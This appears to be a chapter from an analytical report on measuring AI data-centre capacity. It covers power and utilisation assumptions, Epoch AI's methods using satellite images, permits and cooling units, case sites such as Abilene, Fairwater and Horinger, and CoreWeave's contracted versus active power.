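Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as busy power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation). They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, that training servers have 80% utilisation, and that inference servers will reach only 20% utilisation by 2030.

If a busy server draws its full rated power, training servers rated at 100 MW draw 84 MW on average, while inference servers with the same rating draw 36 MW. A site's average draw of 36 MW could therefore come from 43 MW of training servers or 100 MW of inference servers.

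The inputs are also weakly supported. In their previous report, the Berkeley researchers assumed 40% utilisation for inference. They lowered it after industry experts said that companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle the rest of the time. Some experts thought idle servers might draw 50% of their rated power, rather than the 20% that researchers had measured. When Smith and colleagues raise both the utilisation and the idle power of inference servers to 30%, American consumption in 2030 rises from 649 to 782 TWh, but the number of servers and the capacity they need stay the same.

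To convert energy to capacity, they assume that data centres draw about half of their grid connection capacity on average, since operators keep spare capacity for failures and maintenance. The 192 TWh used in 2024 averages 22 GW, which implies 44 GW of connections. They describe the 50% figure as poorly documented. Using 40% instead would give 55 GW, and 60% would give 36 GW.

Confusing the two kinds of gigawatt can produce impossible results. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the grid power supplied to American data centres in 2025 at 64.4 GW, including cryptocurrency mines. If that were average consumption, it would amount to 564 TWh for the year, more than the IEA's figure for the whole world. The S&P figure must be closer to peak demand or contracted capacity. It is compatible with Smith and colleagues' projection for 2025, which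 gives 53 GW without cryptocurrency when the 50% rule is applied.

Annual electricity totals also lag behind a fast-growing fleet. Suppose the AI equipment in use worldwide grew steadily from 7 to 17 GW of IT power during 2025 and ran at half its rated power, in buildings with a PUE of 1.145. Its consumption for the year would be about 60 TWh, based on the average of 12 GW rather than the 17 GW in place by December. That is an eighth of the IEA's total of 485 TWh.

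The IEA's separate category for AI sites doesn't isolate this equipment, because it classifies buildings by their purpose. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports a newer IEA count of 93 large "AI factories" with around 50 GW. That capacity is projected, so it can't be compared with chips already running.

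## Measuring AI data centres from satellite images and permits

Sales records can be used to estimate how many AI chips exist, but they don't show where the chips are. Analysts can also estimate capacity site by site, by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculating how much computing equipment those units could cool. Epoch AI does most of the public work of this kind and publishes an estimate for each site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the procedure and how large its errors have been.

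### Finding a site

Researchers usually learn of a data centre from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases or social media before they look for it in satellite images. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. They scanned satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings there, and matched them to an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

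Searching satellite images without a lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that even very large data centres can look too generic to pick out, and that smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Any list that starts from news reports will therefore over-represent large sites.

### What is visible from above

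Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, stands around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, look like shipping containers in a row along the building. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

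These signs vary by country and design. Substations are often indoors in China, and sometimes in the United Arab Emirates because of the heat. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too, but their cooling towers are outside.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels 10 m across, small enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 cm or less. Commercial images that sharp can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and cloud cover can delay them.

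Ordinary satellite images don't show what is inside a finished building. Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that this limited the images' use for tracking computing power, since the number, type and power consumption of the chips are hard to determine. The Federation of American Scientists report acknowledges that the chips can't be seen but argues that the images are useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Its author also helped to label images for Epoch AI's database, so the report is not an independent assessment of the method. As a partial workaround, the report suggests using photographs taken before the roof goes on, which may show where the rows of racks will stand.

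Satellite images don't show how heat leaves the racks, which matters for judging whether a data centre can host frontier AI chips. Chillers and cooling towers can look the same whether air or liquid carries heat away from the chips. A building with a lot of cooling for its floor area probably holds dense, liquid-cooled racks, but the image can't confirm it.

### Dating construction

Large data centres open in stages, so analysts have to decide when each building started running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows how much the evidence can differ within one site. The site is an eight-building campus in Texas where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

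| Buildings | Estimated start | Main evidence | IT power of the site so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | finished exterior, neatly parked cars, and an announcement by the developer, Crusoe | 103 MW |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | expected completion date in a regulatory filing, consistent with later images | 206 MW |
| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | finished exterior in March, plus extra time after Oracle implied in April that they were not yet running | 412 MW |
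| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | Oracle's statement on an earnings call | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | the time Building 3 took to go through the same stages | 824 MW |

A quarter of the site's current 824 MW depends on the assumption that the last two buildings kept pace with an earlier one. A similar assumption has failed at this site before. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its researchers had dated the start of operations at Buildings 3 and 4 to 1 April 2026, until an Oracle post on 22 April implied that only about 200 MW was operational. Their figure for the site was about twice the correct one for those three weeks.

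A data centre can look finished from the outside months before it starts operating. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the first building's cooling units and generators looked complete in September 2025, though construction was still visible around them. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the start of operations to 16 April 2026, based on a post by Microsoft. An analyst who counted the capacity as soon as the cooling looked complete would have been nearly seven months early.

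Company announcements can also overstate construction progress. In October 2024, Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman that would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In an April 2025 press release, it said the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that parts of the foundations were still missing in an image taken 18 days earlier. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August, and by then Khazna had moved the target for its first phase to December 2026.

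Many American developers face long waits for grid connections and plan to generate power on site from natural gas. Satellite tracking by the International Energy Agency (IEA) indicates that only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building, so an inventory that added up announced megawatts would also count the projects that have not. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes the early stage of many of them to technical and financial hurdles.

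### Reading permits

Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air. Many local governments in the United States post these documents online. A permit gives at least the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

Operators often install enough backup generation to power the whole site at peak demand. If so, a permit for 50 generators of 3 MW each would suggest about 150 MW of facility power, minus any spare capacity. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. In those cases, adding up the generators would underestimate the site's power demand.

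Permits also show what an owner is allowed to build, which can differ from what is on the site. xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, had clearance for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An estimate based on the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October 2025 shows 12.

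Utilities' records can help where permits do not. The Memphis utility published annotated images of an 8 MW and a 150 MW substation at Colossus. A third substation looked about as big as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility later said it expected to supply that amount.

### From cooling units to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits the computing equipment it can run. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict a unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. There are separate models for chillers and cooling towers. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

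IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling has to remove along with the heat from the computers. It must lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. From these measurements the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' flow as 144,480 US gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure therefore converts to 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW, within 1% of the prediction.

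The match is impressive, but because the convention assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C as it passes through the tower, it confirms only that the model can predict the towers' rated flow from the size and number of their fans. It doesn't show how much heat the building produces. With Google's default peak PUE of 1.2, the first formula would give the building between 175 and 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each of the three completed buildings at 79 MW. At this site, 210.5 MW of cooling therefore doesn't imply nearly that much IT power, perhaps because Google installed spare towers or runs them well below their rating.

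### From chips to megawatts and back

When a company discloses how many chips a site has, there is a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Like the estimate from chip sales, the formula allows 1,833 W of server power for each GB200 GPU and adds 14% for other IT equipment. If Building 1 at Abilene has 50,000 of these GPUs, it needs 50,000 × 1,833 W × 1.14 = 104 MW, almost the same as the 103 MW estimate in the table above.

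Epoch AI converts the result to computing power by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's maximum 8-bit speed. Nvidia's data sheets usually quote this speed for a special mode that doubles it but that most work can't use, so Epoch AI halves the quoted figure. Halving the H100's listed 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations a second gives 1.979 × 10¹⁵, which defines one H100-equivalent. Abilene's 2.02 × 10²¹ operations a second are therefore about 1.02 million H100-equivalents.

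For most sites no one has disclosed the chips, so the researchers guess the chip type and divide the site's IT power by the IT power that one such chip needs. They base the guess on who owns the site and what that company was buying one quarter before the building opened. For instance, they assume that a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s, and that a Google building from early 2026 holds a mix of two TPU generations. Occasionally an image helps identify the chip. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene have the same design as the earlier ones but slightly larger chillers, which Epoch AI takes as a sign of the slightly more power-hungry B300.

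Inferring which chips a site holds is the least reliable step in measuring frontier capacity. A hall that opened in 2025 with the previous year's chips would look the same from above as one full of GB200 racks, and the database would probably list the newer chips for both. The inference also depends on knowing the owner, which Epoch AI could name for 86 of 96 sites, though not always with confidence.

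The cooling formula estimates how much a building could host, which is closer to ready capacity if the power is connected. The chip formula uses a disclosed chip count, so it measures capacity in use. If the two estimates disagree, the building may be partly empty.

### How large the errors are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large when it has identified the equipment correctly. In two cases where its researchers learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right, and in others its predictions fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value. But the researchers had already adjusted the model to reduce its errors on those reference cases, so its errors at a new site could easily be larger.

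More cautiously, they expect 80% of IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 MW would therefore have an 80% chance of being between 71 and 140 MW. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the cooling method gave about 200 to 500 MW for the first Colossus site, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

Combining several sources of evidence can narrow the range of an estimate. For the facility power of one building at Abilene, the researchers had six sources, including direct reports of its capacity and the results of the cooling and chip models. These gave values from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. Later evidence supports this estimate. Oracle said in September 2026 that six buildings had 618 MW of IT power, or 103 MW each, which matches Crusoe's earlier figure. Multiplying 103 MW by the default peak PUE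 of 1.4 gives 144 MW. The site's two substations, of 200 MW and 1 GW, total 1,200 MW, which is also close to the 1,176 MW that eight buildings of 147 MW would need.

The largest published error came from mistaking air-cooled equipment for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin. The researchers' cooling-tower model gave 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The figure was too high because a cooling tower evaporates water and so removes far more heat per fan than a dry unit does.

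Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across, cooling a closed loop of water. Epoch AI now estimates the first building at 369 MW of IT power. If all 172 fans serve that building, each removes the heat from roughly 2 MW of computers. The slightly smaller fans on Google's towers in Omaha are rated at 15 MW each. The original result was about four times too high, and the researchers noticed the error only because the number was absurd. A similar mistake that turned 100 MW into 200 MW might have gone unnoticed.

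The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because no cooling fans are obvious from above. This is a serious gap, since Amazon owns the second-largest site in the database. Researchers have to rely on permits, company statements and chip counts instead. Epoch AI's first count of Trainium2 chips, which it based mainly on the size of Amazon's data centres, was nearly 80% too high.

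Some buildings on an AI campus are not used for AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the final size of Meta's Prometheus campus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. An industry expert had explained that five of the buildings were not the ones Meta had refitted with H100s, and that one of the tent-like halls was not for AI.

Company statements and insiders exposed several of these mistakes, which new images alone might not have revealed. The method works best where companies disclose the most, mainly in the United States.

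### Huawei's Horinger site

Data centres in China are harder to measure because companies there disclose less. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used cooling equipment to distinguish the AI buildings from the others. Roofs in the southern and western zones are crowded with cooling towers and chillers, while one northern building has three towers and a few small chillers and its neighbour has none visible in the images. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone and estimated 286 MW of IT power for the four finished buildings in the other two zones.

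They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because the satellite records each colour at a different moment and a running fan turns in between. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026, and Cottier and Bye expected the last to start by December.

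Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's operating capacity much lower, at 170 MW, rising to 216 MW with the fourth building. The researchers multiplied each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area, which reduced the four-building total from 286 MW to 216 MW. The adjusted figure estimates what the buildings do host rather than what they could host. The other 70 MW is cooled space that apparently has no racks in it. However, the 76% is an average for the whole district, and Huawei's own halls could be fuller or emptier.

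Estimating the number of chips from power adds more uncertainty. Cottier and Bye assumed that chips reach a building four months after they are sold, and inferred the mix of chip models from Huawei's sales over time. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger also illustrates the difference between AI capacity and frontier capacity. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site belongs in a count of AI data centres but not in one of frontier chips in use. We can't tell from the images whether its halls could support a rack like the GB300. The campus has plenty of outdoor cooling, but its buildings have three storeys, which makes it less likely that they could hold such heavy racks.

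### What the tracked sites add up to

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Sites range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW, and the five largest account for 28% of the IT power. Their average power draw is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
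|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 MW | 446,000 | 1,210 |
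| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

The last column roughly indicates which chips the researchers assigned to each site, because GB200s provide about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power and H100s about 690. On that basis, Colossus 2, Abilene, Prometheus and the two Fairwater sites are mostly or entirely Blackwell, with a combined 3.75 GW. This is a useful minimum for Blackwell capacity in use, although for many buildings the researchers guessed the chip type from sales and ownership.

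The errors at different sites aren't fully independent, because many of the estimates use the same cooling models and overheads. If one of these is 15% too high, every estimate that depends on it is too high as well. If the errors were independent, they would largely cancel, and the total of 15.7 GW would probably be right to within 10%. Dating errors also inflate the total, because sites that seem finished tend to be counted too early.

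The total also leaves out a lot by design. The researchers prioritise large sites and, with some exceptions, include only those that started operating in 2024 or later. Sites below 100 MW are the most likely to be missing, and together they could hold a lot of computing power. Most of the included sites are in the United States, and 37 of the 99 are in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska or Iowa. The researchers accept smaller sites abroad to partly offset this.

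This sample is highly unrepresentative of the world's data centres, because new, large, purpose-built American sites are the most likely to have liquid cooling and frontier chips. The proportion of the 99 sites that could host a GB300 rack is therefore almost no guide to the proportion elsewhere.

The IEA's tracking of "AI factories" selects for similar sites. Their capacity tripled in 18 months, which is equivalent to more than doubling each year. But the IEA also reports that electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% over 2025. The two figures may cover different sets of buildings, and consumption over a year lags behind the capacity in place at the end of it. The agency also notes that operators fill new data centres with servers gradually, so some of the capacity visible from space probably has no servers yet.

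### How much of the world the sites cover

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and 44% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. For 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

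It is tempting to use this percentage to scale the sites up to a world total. Dividing 15.7 GW by 0.46 gives 34 GW of IT power, and the ends of the interval give 20 and 52 GW. But the percentage comes from dividing the computing power of the tracked sites by a world total from chip sales:

coverage = computing power at tracked sites ÷ world computing power from chip sales

Dividing the tracked sites' computing power by their coverage therefore gives exactly the sales estimate, regardless of what the satellite images show. If the sales estimate is 20% too high, the coverage will be too low and the scaled-up total will also be 20% too high. The scaled-up total can't confirm the sales estimate, because the calculation always makes them match.

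Scaling up the power in this way also introduces an error, because the 46% is a share of computing power. Chips outside the database are probably older on average and so need more electricity for the same work, which should put the true total above 34 GW. The earlier calculation from chip sales gives about 39 GW when extended to the end of September 2026, which allows a quarter for installation.

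The identified sites set a minimum for estimates based on chip sales, since every running chip must first have been made. A sales model that implied less than about 15 GW of AI chips in operation would contradict the site count. The current model implies more than twice that, so it is consistent with the count, but the count can't confirm or rule out the remaining 20 GW or so. Checking that remainder would require a search for the smaller, older and foreign sites that the database was designed to leave until later.

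## Company statements and equipment orders as evidence of ready capacity

Companies sometimes tell investors whether they are short of chips or of buildings to put them in. Neither chip sales records nor satellite images of finished buildings show this. The statements help in estimating ready capacity because they indicate how much suitable space is spare. A company with chips it can't plug in presumably has few empty halls with power and liquid cooling, so its ready capacity is close to its capacity in use.

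### Chips with nowhere to run

Satya Nadella said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in, in response to worries about a glut of computing power. In the remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, he called power his biggest issue, then explained that he meant "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". So he was short of finished buildings in places with electricity, rather than of electricity in general. He didn't say how many chips were affected, so the remark can't be converted into megawatts.

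Microsoft's later statements and spending are consistent with a continuing shortage but don't show what was scarce. In October 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors to expect too little capacity until at least June 2026. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft was still rationing chips in July 2026, supplying its own Copilot assistant before customers of its Azure cloud. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the September quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion. Late buildings could explain the lower spending, but so could late chips or a lease that began a few weeks after the quarter ended.

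Other large buyers have described similar limits. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on an earnings call in October 2025 that power was perhaps the industry's bottleneck and that chips might be next. Amazon's warehoused GB300 racks suggest that some of its sites were still short of power in the summer of 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed power, land and supply chains as constraints in February 2026. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in January 2026 that the company would be short of computing capacity for much of the year, until more of its own facilities opened. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Oracle had delayed some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials, though Oracle said all its milestones were on track.

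All these executives had reasons to say that a lack of buildings was limiting sales, since the claim makes slow growth look better and helps justify very large budgets. Nadella's remark is somewhat more credible than the rest, because a chief executive gains little by admitting that he bought expensive chips too early.

### CoreWeave's late building

The best-documented case is CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and reports its power every quarter. On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), held that November, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that an outside developer was behind schedule with a large data centre. "There's plenty of power right now", he said, but CoreWeave lacked "powered shells", which are buildings with electricity connected. Nadella's "warm shells" are much the same thing, so the two men disagree less than they seem to. On the previous quarter's call, CoreWeave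 had already ranked powered shells as the main bottleneck, ahead of the grid, GPUs and transformers, according to StatementDog's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

CoreWeave cut its forecast of 2025 capital spending from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, according to Gerut (2025), *CoreWeave's earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*. The company was still buying equipment, but it counts equipment as capital spending only once it is in service. Until then, it records the equipment as "construction in progress", which grew by $2.8 billion in one quarter, to $6.9 billion.

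The $6.9 billion gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips that were waiting. If all of it had gone on Blackwell GPUs at about $40,000 each, CoreWeave would have had about 170,000 of them, which would need about 360 MW of IT power. The true number must be lower, because the $6.9 billion also covers the rest of each server and CoreWeave's own building projects. CoreWeave added about 260 MW of active power in the next quarter.

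Intrator had an obvious motive to blame a developer, because CoreWeave was lowering its forecasts that day. But he also predicted that CoreWeave would make up most of the delay by the end of March 2026, which investors could check. AllMind's *Q4 2025 CoreWeave Inc Earnings Call* records that the late halls arrived sooner than investors had been led to expect. The affected customer also agreed to a later delivery date and kept the full value of its contract, which it would have been less likely to do if CoreWeave had failed to get chips.

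CoreWeave cut its planned spending by 40%, but its power capacity fell short by much less. It had aimed for more than 900 MW of active power by the end of 2025, lowered that to more than 850 MW, and met the lower target. An estimate based only on the spending cut would have greatly overstated the missing capacity.

### The steps from contract to live hall

A company can sign for power years before it runs a chip on it. Four stages lie between.

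**Shell.** A contractor lays the foundations and puts up the frame, walls and roof. Satellite images show this stage best.

To connect a data centre to the grid, the utility may need to build a line and a substation, and the developer has to obtain transformers. This work happens alongside construction and often finishes after it.

During fit-out, electricians and pipefitters install switchgear, batteries, generators, power rails, coolant distribution units (CDUs) and pipes. This stage largely determines whether the hall can take a 132 kW rack.

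During commissioning, engineers test each system, then the whole hall together. They use electric heaters in place of the computers and cut the grid supply to check that the generators start. In a liquid-cooled hall, they also flush debris from the pipes.

Racks usually arrive after that, and technicians spend weeks or months wiring and testing them before a customer accepts them.

Companies use "powered shell" loosely. In the property trade, the term often means a building that has electricity but no fit-out, which is less than Nadella seems to have meant. Such a building is not yet ready capacity, because it still needs the months of fit-out that make it suitable for frontier chips.

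### Contracted and active power

CoreWeave reports "contracted" power, which it has secured under lease or similar agreements, and "active" power, the part of the contracted total that is already available to it. Most of the quarterly figures come from CoreWeave's own filings and releases. The figures for June 2025 and March 2026 are in MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* and *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and those for September 2026 are in Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

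| End of | Active power | Contracted power | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.36 GW | 1.3 GW | 28% |
| March 2025 | 0.42 GW | 1.6 GW | 26% |
| June 2025 | 0.47 GW | 2.2 GW | 21% |
| September 2025 | 0.59 GW | 2.9 GW | 20% |
| December 2025 | 0.85 GW | 3.1 GW | 27% |
| March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 3.5 GW | 29% |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW | 41% |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 4.6 GW | 37% |

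Counting CoreWeave's contracted power as existing capacity would have overstated its size almost fivefold in September 2025 and by a factor of 2.7 a year later.

The active share is a poor measure of construction progress because new contracts lower it. CoreWeave's share fell in September 2025 even though its active power rose by 120 MW, because it signed contracts for more than 600 MW in the same quarter.

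A better measure is how long active power takes to reach an earlier contracted total. CoreWeave had 1.3 GW under contract at the end of 2024, and its active power passed that level between March and June 2026, 15 to 18 months later. Active power also took 15 to 18 months to pass the March 2025 contracted total of 1.6 GW. Reaching the June 2025 total of 2.2 GW will take more than 18 months, since CoreWeave expects just over 1.85 GW to be active at the end of 2026. This suggests that the wait is lengthening, although the comparison is of totals rather than particular sites, and some recently contracted sites may open before older ones.

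The September 2026 quarter also shows chips arriving faster than the buildings to house them. CoreWeave received equipment early and spent $14.5 billion, at least $1 billion more than it had forecast. It raised its outlook for revenue, profit and spending but, as Global Data Center Hub points out, left its target for active power unchanged.

Some announced power is even less certain than contracted power. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Intrator mentioned more than 1.5 GW of further potential from land with access to power, options to expand existing sites, and letters of intent. CoreWeave leaves all of this out of its contracted figure, but other developers may count such power in theirs. CoreWeave's 360 MW in Indonesia is under contract but will only start to open about 18 months after the call.

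CoreWeave's active power appears to be close to the IT power of its running chips. At the end of 2024, the company had more than 250,000 GPUs on more than 360 MW, or about 1,440 W per GPU. Epoch AI puts an H100's IT power at 1,453 W. Both of CoreWeave's numbers are rounded and the fleet included other GPUs, so the match is partly luck, but it would be hard to explain if half the active power had been idle or if the 360 MW had included much power for cooling. In August 2026, Intrator called near-term capacity "effectively sold out". At CoreWeave, at least, capacity in use is nearly the same as ready capacity.

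Not all of CoreWeave's capacity holds frontier chips. The company still rents out older Ampere and Hopper GPUs, some of them in the 360 MW it ran before Blackwell chips arrived in quantity. The roughly 1.3 GW it has added since is a reasonable upper estimate of its frontier capacity, provided it has not refitted many older halls. CoreWeave (2026) reports getting the first Vera Rubin NVL72 running in the second quarter of 2026, so some halls can already host the next generation of rack, but it doesn't say how many megawatts of its capacity could.

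The ratio also does not apply to the rest of the industry, because CoreWeave has grown unusually fast and rents most of its buildings, while companies like Google and Amazon already had gigawatts of working data centres.

### Halls standing empty

A data centre can be finished before the local grid can power it. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, one belonging to Digital Realty and the other to Stack Infrastructure, were empty and might stay that way for years. Each was designed for 48 MW, but the city's utility could not yet supply them, and its $450 million grid upgrade was due to finish in 2028.

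These 96 MW are not ready capacity, and it is unclear whether the sites could host frontier racks even with full power. Digital Realty applied to build its site in 2019, about five years before the first NVL72 racks, so the original design can't have allowed for them. The owners could still change the fit-out while they wait for power.

In China, many new computing centres had electricity and chips but too few customers. Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* in March 2025 that local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build AI data centres after ChatGPT appeared. She cited Chinese news outlets that put the unused share of newly built computing resources at up to 80%. Many of the centres were in remote regions, where cheap electricity suited training, but demand was moving towards inference, for which users want computers nearby. Rental prices for GPUs had also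 collapsed.

The 80% figure is easy to misuse. It was an upper estimate from trade reporting, not a census, and it described idle chips already installed in data centres more than empty rooms. It is also weak evidence of capacity for frontier racks, because these centres mostly held older or weaker chips, often in small clusters. The lack of customers in early 2025 may not have lasted, given how fast the use of AI has grown.

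The causes differ enough that a single count of "idle data centres" would mean very little:

| Case | Live power | Chips | Customers | Suits frontier racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's late site, 2025 | no, building unfinished | bought and waiting | signed | probably |
| Some Amazon sites, 2026 | too little | GB300 racks in storage | probably | probably |
| Two Santa Clara sites, 2025 | too little | none | probably | unclear |
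| New Chinese centres, early 2025 | yes | mostly installed, often idle | too few | mostly unclear |
| Huawei's Horinger campus, 2026 | yes, in most buildings | about a quarter of racks apparently missing | unclear | unclear |

The Chinese cases could add to ready capacity beyond what is in use, but only if the halls can power and cool a rack like the GB300. The American cases add none. This fits the executives' complaints, though reporters are also more likely to write about a stranded building than about one waiting two weeks for a delivery.

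### Turning cooling equipment into megawatts

Another approach is to count the equipment that makes a hall suitable for frontier AI chips. Builders install coolant distribution units (CDUs) before the racks arrive, so CDU shipments could be used to find ready capacity that doesn't yet show up in chip sales.

Suppose manufacturers ship 1,000 coolant distribution units (CDUs) of HPE's size, each able to remove 1.3 MW of heat. Their combined cooling capacity is 1.3 GW, but each unit serves at most eight GB300 racks of 132 kW, so the 1,000 units support about 1.06 GW of racks. If operators keep a quarter of the units as spares, the figure drops to 0.8 GW.

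Cold-plate shipments are harder to convert into capacity because the number of plates per rack depends on the design. An NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so it needs 108 plates if each chip has its own, but only 36 if one plate covers a module of two GPUs and a CPU. A million plates are therefore enough for about 9,300 or 27,800 racks, depending on the design. At 150 kW per rack, including other IT equipment, that is 1.4 GW or 4.2 GW. Cold plates also ship with the servers, so counting them adds little to what chip sales already show.

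Market researchers more often publish revenue, which can be checked against chip sales. Dell'Oro puts the 2025 liquid-cooling market at almost $3 billion. The liquid-cooling parts inside a GB300 rack cost about $380,000 per megawatt, so $3 billion would equip at most 7.9 GW if buyers spent it all on those parts. If coolant distribution units (CDUs) and pipework cost as much again, it would equip 3.9 GW. The estimate from chip sales, 5 to 7 GW of NVL72 racks sold by the end of 2025, falls inside that range. The two estimates are consistent, but this is a weak check, because changing the assumed cost of the CDUs could give almost any answer between 3 and 8 GW, and some of the revenue came from cooling for other chips.

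### TrendForce's 33%

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, estimated in August 2025 that the share of liquid cooling in AI data centres would rise from 14% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and later forecast 47% for 2026. These percentages cover only AI data centres, which are a minority of the world's capacity, but news reports sometimes quote such figures as if they applied to all data centres.

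Even within AI data centres, TrendForce's 33% could refer to installed equipment or to equipment sold in 2025. According to the chip-sales estimates, NVL72 racks made up a quarter to a third of the 21 GW for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The stock at the end of 2024 was about 7 million H100-equivalents, which would need around 10 GW at the H100's efficiency. That leaves about 11 GW for chips sold in 2025, and NVL72 racks made up roughly half of it, since nearly all of them were sold that year. TrendForce's 33% is therefore closer to a share of the installed stock, or to a share of a chip count that includes many small air-cooled chips.

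A facility can also have liquid cooling without being able to host frontier AI chips. Google has cooled several generations of TPUs with liquid, and some operators did the same with H100s, at far lower rack densities than a GB300 needs. The share of AI equipment that is liquid-cooled is therefore an upper limit on the share in frontier racks.

### Orders, shipments and working halls

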